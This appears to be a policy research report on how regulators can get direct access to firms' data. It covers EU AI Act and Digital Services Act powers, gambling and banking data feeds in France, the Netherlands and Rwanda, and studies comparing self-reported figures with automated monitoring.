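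The final text adds two things Uuk had asked for, a requirement that experts declare their interests and rules on dismissing them. Uuk also wanted a duty to publish summaries of evaluations, but the text does not include one. It also does not expressly give evaluators a version of the model without its safety measures, although the Commission can still ask for one because the list is open-ended.

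### Datasets and logs of high-risk systems

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale are safe, will supervise most high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives them full access to a provider's documentation and to the datasets used to train, validate and test the system, as far as their tasks require. Where appropriate, they can get this access through an API.

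This is the AI Act's clearest provision for obtaining data directly from a company, but it covers only the data used to build the system. An authority could use it to check whether a hiring tool's training data included enough older applicants, but not how the tool ranked older applicants last month.

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* entitles an authority to a high-risk system's automatically generated logs if the authority makes a reasoned request, but the provider has to hand over only the logs under its control. If a bank runs another company's credit-scoring software on the bank's own servers, the software company may have no logs to give.

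The authority could then turn to the bank, because Article 74 extends the EU's general product-safety powers to deployers. For a bank's credit-scoring system, the authority would normally be the financial supervisor, which already knows the bank. If the supervisor still cannot finish its investigation without information about the underlying general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office, under the European Commission's *Article 75*, to obtain the information and pass on what is relevant within 30 days.

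Source code is harder to get. An authority must need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and must first have exhausted testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. In practice, the authority will usually have to examine the company's own account of its system before it can read the code.

National authorities may not be ready to use these powers. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point.

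### Inspecting a company's own chatbot

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over some products. With a few exceptions, the Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include a chatbot made by the model's developer. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates these powers to 2 August 2026.

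ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* lets officials enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy data on any medium, question staff and seal records. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compares the inspection powers to those in competition law, under which officials search companies' offices for evidence of cartels. The negotiations on the revision also produced an explicit "simple request" for information, which a company may ignore, though it has to answer if the AI Office issues a formal decision instead.

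The right to enter premises applies only within the EU, so it doesn't cover a company's main offices and servers if they are in the United States. The AI Office can inspect remotely, order a company to give access to its AI systems and explain them, and require it to keep data. This last power may be the most useful, since an authority cannot read logs that a company deleted before the investigation began.

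These powers plausibly reach users' conversations. Their main limit is that the AI Office may use them only to supervise and enforce the Act. An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system, so most of its provider's duties concern telling users they are dealing with AI, marking generated content and avoiding banned practices such as harmful manipulation. An official would have good reason to read conversations when investigating manipulation, but probably not when only checking the company's quarterly count of harmful answers, because the Act does not require such a count.

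### The older powers over online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gave the Commission similar powers over online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, these companies must provide data that the Commission needs to assess their compliance, and explain how their algorithms work. Article 72 lets the Commission monitor compliance by ordering access to a company's databases and algorithms and requiring it to keep documents.

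Article 75a seems to be based on this model, but it refers to "AI systems" where the older law refers to "databases and algorithms". The difference could matter because a platform can hardly deny that its stored records are a database, but an AI company could argue that its conversation logs are not part of its AI system. The AI Office might then have to rely on its power to inspect data.

In January 2025, while investigating the social network X, the Commission used its platform powers to request access to some of X's commercial APIs so that it could study content moderation and how accounts go viral. It also ordered X to preserve documents about future changes to its recommendation algorithms until the end of that year. This kind of API access lets officials run their own searches instead of waiting for X to answer questions. However, the request was limited to one company and one investigation,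 and it mainly covered content that users had posted for others to see, whereas most chatbot conversations are private.

### Access by agreement

Before August 2026, the Commission could get hands-on access to a frontier model only if the company agreed. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while Anthropic held four or five meetings with officials about its Mythos model without getting as far as discussing access. The Commission's spokesman would not say whether the Commission had asked for access.

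The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had tested Mythos directly. It works by agreement with companies, and an agreement can end or not cover the next model. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic gave the institute no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to hosting outside evaluators within the company. Anthropic made both decisions itself and may have had good reasons for them.

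A company that wants the results of voluntary testing may share more than a court could make it disclose. The testing also produces evidence before release, when a developer can still fix a problem easily. Like any test, however, it cannot show how people will use the model after release.

The United States' arrangement is harder to classify. An executive order of June 2026 ruled out any licensing requirement and called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

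Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. That seems to describe the pressure on companies fairly, since few would refuse access to a government that has just forced a competitor's models off the market. It is harder to judge how much the government sees, because the administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information. Washington's AI safety body had no head at the time, according to Euronews' *Washington AI-biztonság felügyeletével foglalkozó kormányzati szerve vezető nélkül maradt* (2026).

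Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed going further by putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, writes that the Hungarian minister Zoltán Tanács wants an international agreement on developing AI safely. A resident team could notice things that nobody knew to ask about, such as a new internal model or a safety test that the company quietly dropped. Bank supervisors get some of this benefit from frequent contact with the firms they oversee. A team's value would depend on what it could read without asking and whether it could report to Brussels without the company's approval.

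### Is any of this a standing feed?

None of these arrangements gives an authority a permanent feed of data on how people use AI systems. The nearest legal basis for one is a paragraph in Article 14 of the implementing regulation, which requires the Commission to define the methods and duration when a company shares "real or near real-time information" through an API. The Commission may first invite the provider to suggest other ways of sharing the information in real time.

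The paragraph shows that the Commission expects to receive live data in some cases, but it creates no separate right to demand that data. The Commission would still need to justify a feed under one of its other powers. For example, if it suspected that a provider's monitoring was missing dangerous requests, it might ask under Article 91 for live counts of blocked and allowed requests over three months. The Regulation sets no maximum duration, so the Commission might extend the feed while its doubts lasted. The provider could reply that the information was no longer necessary for assessing compliance, and this argument would get stronger the longer the feed ran without revealing a problem.

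Of these laws, only the Digital Services Act sets up a permanent data feed, a database of platforms' content moderation decisions. It covers only cases in which a platform acted. If chatbot companies had to supply a similar database, the company in the earlier example would send the authority records of the 7,200 harmful answers it caught, but not of the 1,800 that went unnoticed in its logs.

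## How do direct-access systems work in banking and online gambling?

Some financial and gambling authorities have for years had the kind of permanent data feed that AI regulators lack. Rwanda's central bank and the French and Dutch gambling authorities read records of individual events from a data store that each regulated firm maintains.

| | Rwanda | France | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enters | Records of single customers and financial products | Account changes, payments, bets and winnings | Payments, game sessions, player limits, interventions with players |
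| How it gets there | The firm's scripts copy it from business systems | A sensor captures traffic between player and operator | The operator's software extracts and converts it |
| Where it is | Separate database at the firm | Safe in mainland France, hosted by the operator | Separate repository in the Netherlands, run by the operator |
| Who can read it | The firm and the central bank | Only the authority's officers | The operator, the gambling authority and, for its own set, the tax authority |
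| How fresh it is | Collected daily or monthly | Recorded in real time, read when officers choose | In the repository within 30 minutes of extraction |

### Rwanda's scripts

The National Bank of Rwanda collects data from more than 600 sources, according to Crisanto and colleagues, including banks, insurers, microfinance lenders, pension funds, currency exchange bureaus, telecoms operators and money transfer firms. The institutions' scripts fill databases, from which the central bank extracts records through an encrypted channel, some daily and some monthly.

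A data dictionary defines the data the central bank wants, and the central bank updates it often to keep up with changes in the financial system. Once the data arrive, software from an outside vendor checks their quality, stores them, applies the central bank's rules and displays the results. The central bank takes over much of the work of turning records into figures, though the institutions still match their own records to the dictionary first.

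The project improved the institutions' records as well as the central bank's view of them. Firms had to clean up their customer data, and some digitised their loan applications for the first time. This is plausible, because a script can only extract records that are stored digitally. However, Crisanto and colleagues relied on public documents and interviews with authorities, and they name no Rwandan bank among their outside contributors. Their description also dates from 2020.

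The scripts are the weak point because they can miss records. If a lender manages its worst debts in a spreadsheet outside its main loan system, a script that copies every loan in that system will still leave those debts out. The central bank's software might detect a missing interest rate or an impossible date in the loans it receives, but it would not detect the missing debts because it has no record of them to check.

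Rwanda's central bank had the only working pull system among the ten authorities that Crisanto and colleagues studied. Singapore's authority was exploring a seamless connection to firms' systems but found it difficult in practice. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had just launched a competition for ways to monitor small banks on demand, because these banks supplied only quarterly totals. Old computer systems are one obstacle, since banks and authorities have built many other processes around them. Countries just starting to build their data systems may therefore find it easier to adopt a new method, which may partly explain why Rwanda had a working pull system before the others.

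### France's sensor and safe

A French law of 2010 requires online gambling operators to record players' activity in real time on equipment in mainland France. All data exchanged between player and operator must pass through this equipment, which consists of a *sensor* that captures the data and a *safe* that stores them. ANJ's *Technical Requirements* (2021), a draft decision by the French gambling authority, sets out the details, some of which may differ in later versions.

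Suppose a player bets €20 on a football match. The player's connection goes to the sensor before it reaches the operator's game software. The sensor relays the bet to the operator's platform, gets the response and writes a record in a standard format. It then authenticates to the safe with a digital certificate and deposits the record. The safe sends back a receipt, which allows the transaction to continue. An operator would therefore find it hard to run its business normally while secretly leaving the sensor off.

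The requirements list the events the sensor must capture. They include opening an account, confirming an identity, depositing money, setting a betting limit and asking to be banned from gambling, as well as bets, winnings and cancellations. The record of a cancellation must be easy to link to the original event. The sensor can ignore unrelated traffic, such as requests for images.

The safe protects each record in several ways:

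- It gives every event a number, and the numbers must run consecutively without a gap.
- It adds the date and time, from a clock that must stay within a second of standard time.
- It adds a *fingerprint* of the previous record's validation data. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from data, which comes out differently if anyone changes the data.
- It adds a digital signature, which lets the authority check that nobody has altered the record since.
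- It encrypts the result with a key from the ANJ. Anyone can lock data with this key, but only the ANJ can unlock them.

Suppose the operator took bet number 502 from someone who had asked to be banned, and now wants to hide it. If it deletes the record, the numbers skip from 501 to 503. If it renumbers 503 as 502, the signature on that record no longer matches, and neither does the fingerprint in the next one. The operator would have to rebuild every later record and fake the time on each, and the new version would still conflict with any copy the ANJ had already downloaded.

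An operator can seal events in batches rather than one at a time, which helps when thousands of people bet just before a match. It sets how many events a batch can hold and how long it can stay open, and must report both limits to the ANJ. But events in an open batch have no signature yet, so larger batches give an operator more time to tamper with them.

The operator hosts the safe but cannot read the encrypted records inside. Its technicians can restart the safe, configure it and view its technical logs. The sensor can only write to it. ANJ staff with a "reader" role can extract records, and ANJ administrators assign the roles. France's cybersecurity agency rules on the safe's design, and the whole device must be certified within six months of going into operation.

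ANJ officers can download records from their own offices by choosing a period or a range of event numbers. The operator must make at least the last 12 months available this way and supply the software for extracting and checking the records, including a version that works offline. Officers can also visit the site at any time with two hours' notice and copy all or part of the safe onto a secured disk, so they can still get the records if the connection is slow or broken.

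These protections apply only once a record enters the safe, and the operator develops and runs the equipment that determines what goes in. If a programming error made the sensor skip bets from a new phone app, the records in the safe would be correctly numbered and signed, but those bets would be missing. Some information must also come from the operator's platform, because a player's traffic does not contain everything about an event. Certification should catch some recording errors, but an operator can introduce new ones whenever it changes its software.

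The sensor and safe can also disrupt the operator's business. According to the requirements, the equipment could become a single point of failure, and attackers might flood the safe with forged records. Operators must therefore have backup mechanisms, and can run several safes in parallel. Each safe then has its own number sequence, which the ANJ must check separately.

### The Dutch control database

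The Netherlands opened its online gambling market on 1 October 2021. Every licensed operator must maintain a control database, a store of gambling records that the Dutch gambling authority, the Kansspelautoriteit, can read. It resembles the French safe, but the operator's software extracts the records from the operator's own systems, so players' traffic does not have to pass through the database.

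The Kansspelautoriteit's *Specifications for the remote gambling data safe (the CDB)* (2023) require an operator's software to extract each event immediately after the source system registers it, unless the data model specifies otherwise. The software must convert the event into the authority's format and place it in the repository within 30 minutes. The authority then collects the files, usually with automated scripts. Neither side can modify a file in the repository, so an operator that finds a mistake must send a new record that replaces or cancels the old one.

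Before any of this can start, the operator has to prepare a map that matches each field in the authority's data model to a field in its own systems. It must explain how it calculates any values, for example as all winnings minus all stakes, and say which fields it doesn't use. The authority has to approve the map. This lets the authority see some of the judgements that it couldn't see in an ordinary report, such as how the operator matches its own bet categories to the official ones.

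The database identifies players by pseudonyms that only the operator can link to names. The authority can ask for a limited number of identities in special circumstances, such as a fraud investigation. It can also ask for information outside the data model, but the operator has up to four weeks to provide it, so direct access is fast only for questions the authority anticipated when it wrote the model.

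Operators carry out most of the routine checks themselves. They must test data before loading them, audit the checking process at least twice a year and report malfunctions within 72 hours. They must also have the database assessed periodically to see whether it meets the rules. They may hire other companies to build and run the database, but they remain responsible for it.

The Kansspelautoriteit runs an integration test before it allows an operator to use the database. The test covers connection, data transfer and data processing, and many applicants have found it difficult. In 2023 nine companies withdrew their licence applications after failing to complete the test in time, according to *2023 aan de hand van wettelijke opdrachten*, part of the authority's annual report. The authority refused two more applications because of several serious shortcomings, particularly in the database. It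 granted four licences that year.

### Twenty months of bad data

Holland Casino, which runs the Netherlands' legal casinos, received an online licence in time for the market's opening and soon began sending incorrect data. The Dutch gambling regulator ordered it to comply with the rules in a binding instruction that describes what followed (Kansspelautoriteit, 2023).

In December 2021 the authority told Holland Casino that its records of players' gambling limits were wrong. It also complained that the company sent a player's entire history again whenever that player's details changed. Holland Casino forwarded the complaint to a subcontractor, which replied that it could not detect the errors because it could not see what Holland Casino had put in the database. When Holland Casino asked the authority for examples of another error, the authority said the company should be able to find such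 mistakes itself.

In April 2022 the authority issued a new version of its data model and gave operators three months to adopt it. Most had no significant trouble, but Holland Casino needed more time and then failed a series of tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Integration test, September 2022 | Completed 7 of 16 test cases |
| Second integration test, November to December 2022 | Failed to resolve all the problems found |
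| Trial with production data, January 2023 | Failed 6 of 8 checks and fixed 6 of 23 problems |
| Further check, May 2023 | Some improvement, but data still wrong, incomplete and excessive |

During the January trial, two interruptions left the authority unable to process any of the company's data for several days. In May, some records showed events that were almost certainly impossible: players making transactions before they finished registering, limits taking effect before anyone asked for them, and deposits and withdrawals happening at exactly the same moment. In other cases, the authority could not tell whether winnings came from a casino game or a bet.

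Holland Casino replied that the authority's instructions were sometimes incomplete or ambiguous, and that it had fixed everything by February 2023. The complaint about the instructions may have some merit, since the new data model mainly clarified and simplified parts of the old one. But the check in May contradicted the claim that everything had been fixed. The two sides also argued about a daily report that the company produced at around 1:30 a.m. Holland Casino thought the timing was harmless, but the authority insisted on having the report within 30 minutes of midnight, partly because a longer delay would leave more opportunity for manipulation.

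On 13 June 2023 the authority ordered Holland Casino to comply within six weeks. By then the company had been operating online for more than 20 months, and the authority said the bad data had seriously hindered its supervision throughout. The company objected and asked a court to suspend the order, but the court refused in November.

The authority did not accuse Holland Casino of hiding anything and described it as willing to fix the problems. The impossible dates seem to come from poor software rather than fraud, since an operator trying to deceive the authority would presumably have made its data more convincing.

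### Checking the rest of the market

Other operators besides Holland Casino also had faulty data. The annual report for 2023 mentions poor data quality in several operators' databases. The authority also had to expand its storage and processing capacity to handle the data it collected. The following year it began to develop a systematic, periodic test of every operator's data, according to the Kansspelautoriteit's *Beschermen en informeren van consumenten*. It confronted operators that supplied wrong, late or incomplete data, and prepared formal measures against those with persistent problems.

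In December 2025 the trade publication SBC News (2025) reported that a data-quality review in July had found several shortcomings among licensed operators. It also reported that the authority requires operators to update the database promptly whenever they change their games or systems, and to follow the latest data model, then version 1.11. Operators that fail to do so can face enforcement or a licence review.

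Nearly four years after the market opened, the authority was still finding faults in databases that had to pass a test before going live. A test shows only that a database works on the day it is tested. Operators keep adding games and changing suppliers, and the authority keeps revising the model. Any of these changes can break a connection that used to work.

The data have nevertheless become useful. The Kansspelautoriteit (2025) first used them in the April 2025 edition of its twice-yearly market report, to analyse players and their behaviour in more detail. It still asked operators directly for market size figures. A study of new deposit rules, *Tweede meting effecten op de online gokmarkt*, used pseudonymised records from 29 operators, covering July 2024 to May 2025. Researchers needed to compare players' limits before and after the rules changed, which they could hardly have done with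 annual totals.

In its market report on the second half of 2025, the Kansspelautoriteit called its data on legal operators detailed and reliable. The data come from the control databases, its own files and requests to operators. That description can be true even though the July review found errors, because a few wrong timestamps have little effect on an average over many thousands of players. The same errors could ruin a case about whether one operator let one person exceed a limit.

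### What a fixed list leaves out

All three authorities decide in advance which kinds of records they want, which keeps the data manageable and lets them compare firms. The Dutch rules also forbid operators from supplying more than the data model specifies, partly to protect players' privacy. However, a firm can break the law in ways that the specified records do not cover, or that look normal in the data.

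For example, the Kansspelautoriteit (2026) has found that minors who use legal gambling sites often do so through the accounts of adults they know. The database would correctly record the bets, payments and account, but those records would not identify who was using the account. Illegal sites, which minors also use, supply no data.

For other violations, the evidence is in documents. In 2023 the authority fined an operator €3 million for breaking anti-money-laundering rules. It had reviewed the operator's customer investigations and found that many began only after the customers had lost large sums. Payment records could help an official choose which customers to look at, but the official would still need to read the files to learn what the operator had asked customers about their income, and when. In 2024 the authority acted against 13 operators over suspected illegal conditions on withdrawals,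 such as minimum amounts. It had started that investigation after reports that players were having trouble withdrawing money.

A list works fairly well for gambling because everyone agrees on what a bet is, how much the player staked and whether the player won. A list for a chatbot would be harder to write because harm is a matter of judgement.

### The power to refuse a licence

French operators must declare that their recording equipment is working before they can take a bet. Dutch operators must pass the integration test before they can open. The authority has a strong position at that stage because delay costs the applicant money, while the authority can wait. Nine Dutch companies withdrew in 2023, before they could supply bad data from a live business.

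The same power is harder to use after a company opens. In October 2022, the Dutch authority told Holland Casino that it intended to suspend the company's licence, then gave the company another test and a trial period. The authority dropped the plan in February 2023 because it had a milder measure available. This was probably reasonable, since suspension would have closed a large legal business over faulty data. But it meant that Holland Casino could keep taking bets that the authority could not properly supervise.

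None of the AI laws discussed earlier requires a company to have a working data connection before it releases a model. An authority that wanted one would usually start in the weaker position, because the company's product would already have millions of users.

### Who extracts the data

In all three countries, the firm still runs the software that captures or extracts the data. The French system gives the firm the least freedom, because the sensor sits in the path of the player's traffic and the operator cannot read the contents of the safe or change them without detection. Rwandan and Dutch firms choose which of their systems to extract data from, although a Dutch operator must get its choices approved. An authority that can read the data still needs a separate way to check that nothing is missing, whether the data comes from a gambling site or an AI system.

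Crisanto and colleagues describe a design that would avoid extraction. The parties to a financial contract would keep a single shared record of it on a distributed ledger, and the supervisor could read it there, so no firm would have to prepare a copy. No financial authority was actively pursuing this in 2020. It would also require two parties who both care whether the record is right, as a borrower and a lender usually do.

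## Is data taken directly more accurate than what firms report?

If a firm's report disagrees with data from its own systems, either could be wrong. To tell which is more accurate, researchers need an outside measurement, such as a satellite reading, or a date when the reporting method changed and little else did. Studies of air pollution, banking and fishing offer both. They suggest that automatic readings are usually more accurate than figures people write down, provided that nobody with something to hide has access to the instrument. But collecting a firm's own estimates faster or in more detail does not make them more accurate.

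### Automatic monitors in Chinese cities

Chinese city governments used to report their own air quality to the central government, which judged city leaders partly on the results. The central government then automated the monitoring stations, on different days in different cities. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from just before and just after the switch at 654 stations for PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Changing the equipment would not make the air dirtier, so the sudden jump suggests that the earlier figures were too low.

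The problem was widespread. *Automating air pollution monitoring* (American Economic Association, 2022) reports that the estimated change was positive in more than 70% of the 123 cities, although it was statistically significant in only 33. In a 2020 version of the paper, Greenstone and colleagues reported that underreporting was greater in cities that were poorer or had dirtier air. New equipment can read higher for technical reasons, but that would not easily explain why poorer cities underreported more.

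Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the result and got similar answers with other weather data and statistical models. In one subsample, they found slight evidence that haze seen by satellite also changed on the day of the switch, but the change was too small to matter.

The reports in this case came from officials whose promotions were at stake. A company has different reasons to distort its figures, such as avoiding a fine, and may be more or less willing to do it. The 35% is therefore good evidence that people understate bad news when they control the numbers, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much an AI company would do so.

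### Water, cotton and contracts

City environmental bureaus kept running the stations after automation, and some found ways to distort the new instruments' readings. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, describe officials spraying water near the sensors and, in Xi'an, stuffing cotton or gauze into the samplers. When the readings fell suspiciously low, the Xi'an officials sometimes took the stuffing out for a while.

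In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid itself. Cities then began giving these firms other work. The probability that a city had awarded a contract to the firm running its own stations rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After such a contract, the stations reported less pollution, but satellite measurements did not change. Fisman and colleagues estimate that this undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities concerned.

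The satellite comparison is not conclusive. Yang (2026), in conference comments also titled *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, points out that the satellite data cover squares about 10 kilometres wide. If a city moved polluters a few kilometres away from a station, the station would correctly record cleaner air while the average over the square stayed the same. A city might also hire the firm that already runs its stations because that is convenient. But some collusion did happen. In Linfen in 2018, the authorities detained 16 people, including staff of the private operator, after tampering that had cut readings by 30–50%.

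A simpler way to distort the data is to switch the monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, studied a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, that was suspected of being shut down deliberately during a notorious traffic jam in 2013. It took 33% fewer samples on days when the local government had forecast bad air. Even if every reading it sent was correct, its average would have been too low.

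### Chimneys and satellites

Since late 2013, China has required more than 14,000 firms to upload hourly emissions readings from automatic monitors to public websites. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) uses these data to study a stricter limit on sulphur dioxide that took effect in July 2014. The limit fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre of chimney gas to 200 in most places, and to 50 in the "key regions", which were the most polluted and populous.

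They compared the monitors' readings with those from a NASA satellite. Because the satellite cannot distinguish between neighbouring chimneys, they used only 35 relatively isolated power plants, each accounting for at least half of the generating capacity within 35 kilometres.

Where the limit was 200, the monitors showed a fall of about 28% and the satellite a fall of about 19%. This is a reasonable match, since the satellite also picks up sulphur dioxide from other sources. In the key regions the monitors showed a fall of about 40%, while the satellite showed none. (The paper gives the 40% as 51%, but on a logarithmic scale, which exaggerates large falls.)

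The plants may have falsified their data, and they had a motive, since the penalties for false data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit. Plants in the key regions also tended to report much better compliance after gaps in their data, which lasted 19 days on average. The plants may instead have shifted production to boilers without monitors, in which case the readings would be accurate but incomplete. Karplus and colleagues found no sign that other factories nearby had increased their emissions enough to hide a real fall.

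The evidence from the key regions is thin, however. Only 190 of the 901 monthly observations come from there, which implies about seven plants. The satellite estimate is also imprecise, and is compatible with a real fall of up to about 17%. That is still less than the 28% expected if the satellite had tracked the monitors as well as it did elsewhere. Karplus said in an interview for Stauffer's *Tracking emissions in China* that "it's hard to know". Many plants evidently sent unflattering data, because nearly half of those in the key regions had still not met the new limit by June 2016.

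American power plants use similar monitors but have to test them every day by feeding in a gas of known concentration and recording the error. They must also repeat the test every quarter at three concentrations, and compare the monitor once or twice a year with a separate, approved method of measurement. They send all the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose software runs thousands of checks and rejects data with critical errors.

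For its 2019 audit, *EPA Effectively Screens Air Emissions Data from Continuous Monitoring Systems*, the EPA Office of Inspector General recalculated more than 234,000 test results from a random sample of 77 generating units. The underlying data supported every pass and fail the plants had reported.

This shows that the American data are consistent, but they could still be inaccurate, because the plants carry out the tests and submit the results. A plant that invented its calibration records carefully enough could presumably satisfy the software. The auditors said that only visits to the plants could fully establish that the data were valid, but the EPA had audited only 16 of more than 1,000 facilities on site between 2016 and the middle of 2018. The reference gases can also be wrong. In 2009 the same office found that the EPA had no reasonable assurance that they were accurate, and the agency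 then set up a programme to check them.

### Banks' estimates of their own risk

A bank has to fund part of each loan with its owners' money, called *capital*, so that losses don't fall on its depositors. Since 2007, large German banks have been able to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. These models estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year. A lower estimate reduces the capital required, which saves the bank money.

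Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested these estimates in *The limits of model-based regulation*. The 45 banks that adopted the new method moved their loans to it in stages, as supervisors approved each model. So for several years, two banks could lend to the same company, but the estimate would affect capital at only one of them. Both banks were predicting the same event, so their estimates should have been about the same, but the estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower.

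The banks' default estimates for these loans were also too low compared with the actual default rates. If the banks had used the actual rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. Yet they charged higher interest on these loans than on their other loans, which suggests they knew the loans were risky.

Some of the gap could reflect which loans banks moved first, since they had to start with the portfolios on which they had the most data. Comparing loans to the same company in the same year removes much of this problem. The bias was also largest when a bank had the most to gain from it, for example when it was short of capital.

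Behn and colleagues stress that their paper is not about outright fraud. Banks did not lower a borrower's estimate when its loan moved to the new method. The bias was worse in loans made after the reform, which suggests that the incentive gradually affected how banks built and used their models, through decisions that may each have looked defensible to the person making them.

Reading the estimates directly from the banks' computers would not have fixed this bias. Germany's central bank already collected data every quarter on each borrower that owed a bank at least €1.5 million, including the bank's estimate of how likely the borrower was to default. The detailed records were still valuable because they also showed which borrowers later defaulted, so researchers could measure a bias that a quarterly total would have hidden.

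### Cameras on fishing boats

Fishing is a useful comparison because its regulators have added direct data to self-reports instead of replacing them. Australian fishers must record in a logbook what they keep, what they throw back, and any contact with protected animals. In July 2015, Australia began requiring cameras on the busier boats in two fisheries, one catching tuna and swordfish on long lines of hooks and the other catching sharks in nets. Analysts on shore aim to review footage of 10% of each boat's hauls, compare it with the logbook, and tell the crew what they find.

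*Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers* (Emery, Noriega and colleagues, 2019) compares logbooks from the six years before cameras were introduced with logbooks from the first two years they were in use. It covers only boats that fished in all eight years, 28 with lines and 16 with nets.

| What fishers wrote in their logbooks | Before cameras | With cameras |
|---|---|---|
| **Line boats, number per 1,000 hooks** | | |
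| Target fish kept | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| Target fish thrown back | 0.70 | 1.37 |
| Unwanted species thrown back | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Turtles | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Seabirds | 0.0006 | 0.0054 |
| **Net boats, number per 1,000 metres of net** | | |
| Unwanted species thrown back | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Seals and sea lions | 0.0001 | 0.0012 |
| Dolphins | 0.0002 | 0.0022 |

The figure for fish kept hardly changed, probably because officials could already check it when a boat landed its catch. The large increases were in things nobody on shore could see before. On line boats, reported discards roughly doubled and reported contacts with seabirds rose ninefold.

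Net boats did not report more discards of unwanted species after the cameras arrived, possibly because the regulator told the industry six months later that it would tolerate incomplete records of discards. Reports of dolphins and seals, which the regulator had said were a priority, rose about tenfold, so fishers seem to have learned which records it considered important.

Putting cameras on fishing boats may not be enough to change what crews report. Emery and colleagues cite a trial in Palau in which boats with cameras reported about the same catches and discards as boats without them. That trial had no random audits and gave crews no feedback.

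The Australian study has no comparison group of boats without cameras, so changes in the sea could explain some of the increases. But dolphins and turtles breed slowly, so their numbers could hardly have multiplied in two years. Before-and-after figures from New Zealand, which also lack a comparison group, show a similar pattern. By April 2025, reported dolphin interactions were about six times as high as before the country put cameras on boats, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Dolphin reports soar as cameras increase*. RNZ (2024) reported that interactions with albatrosses had more than tripled.

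Logbooks were still imperfect. In a later report on the Australian net boats, *An evaluation of the reliability of electronic monitoring and logbook data*, Emery, Noriega and Parsa (2023) found that cameras and logbooks agreed well on most of the catch that boats kept, but less well on discards. Agreement also varied a lot from boat to boat.

### Data from online platforms

Online platforms are more like AI companies than fishing boats are, and the quality of their data has been disappointing. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, analysed the 353 million content moderation decisions that the eight largest social media platforms sent to the European Commission's database in its first 100 days. They compared these records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, with X's the worst. They also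 thought the database's structure did not fully suit what platforms needed to report, so the problems are partly due to the Commission's form.

Outsiders can rarely see the post that a record describes, so a researcher can show that a platform has contradicted itself but usually can't show which version is right.

Platforms also give researchers data through APIs, but this data has gaps. In *TikTok's Research API*, Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025) requested information about videos that volunteers had seen in their TikTok feeds. The API returned nothing, for no apparent reason, for one in eight videos, including some advertisements and some of TikTok's official videos. The researchers could detect these omissions only because the volunteers gave them a separate list of videos known to exist.

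Facebook made a larger mistake in a dataset it gave to researchers studying misinformation, which left out about half of its American users. The dataset omitted users whose political leanings Facebook could not infer, so studies of politics on the platform missed many of its least political users. Facebook apologised in September 2021 and blamed a technical error. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the dataset did not match Facebook's published report on its most viewed content.

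Large companies build data feeds for outsiders as a side project, and their own business doesn't suffer if the feed is wrong. That can explain both the errors here and the impossible timestamps in the Dutch gambling databases without a cover-up.

### Does accurate data reduce harm?

Regulators want accurate data so they can prevent harm, but accurate data does not guarantee that they will. American trucking is an example. The law limits how long truckers can drive without a long rest, because tired drivers are more likely to crash. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made cheating easy. In December 2017, the federal government began requiring most trucks to carry an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records driving time automatically.

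*Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compared small trucking companies with large ones, most of which already had devices that record drivers' hours. After the devices became mandatory, small companies broke the limits on hours much less often. The devices measured hours accurately, but the small companies' crashes did not fall, and their drivers committed more offences such as speeding, which also causes crashes. Drivers who could no longer work past the limits were probably trying to cover the same distance in less time.

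The Chinese evidence is more encouraging. Axbard and Deng (2024), in *Informed Enforcement*, found that real-time air monitors led officials to take more action against polluting firms and choose their targets better, which reduced overall pollution. The effect was stronger where officials were less able to manipulate the data. It was still modest, as Yang gives their estimate as a reduction of 0.42–0.86 micrograms per cubic metre in fine particles, when many Chinese cities had levels above 50.

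Officials also concentrated on areas near the monitors. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (2024) reports that pollution near automatic monitors fell by 3.2% compared with areas farther away. People who live far from a monitor may benefit less, even if total pollution falls. Fisman and colleagues, however, found that after the cities contracted with the monitoring firms, officials took less action against polluters within 15 kilometres of a station and more against distant ones, which tended to be smaller and cleaner.

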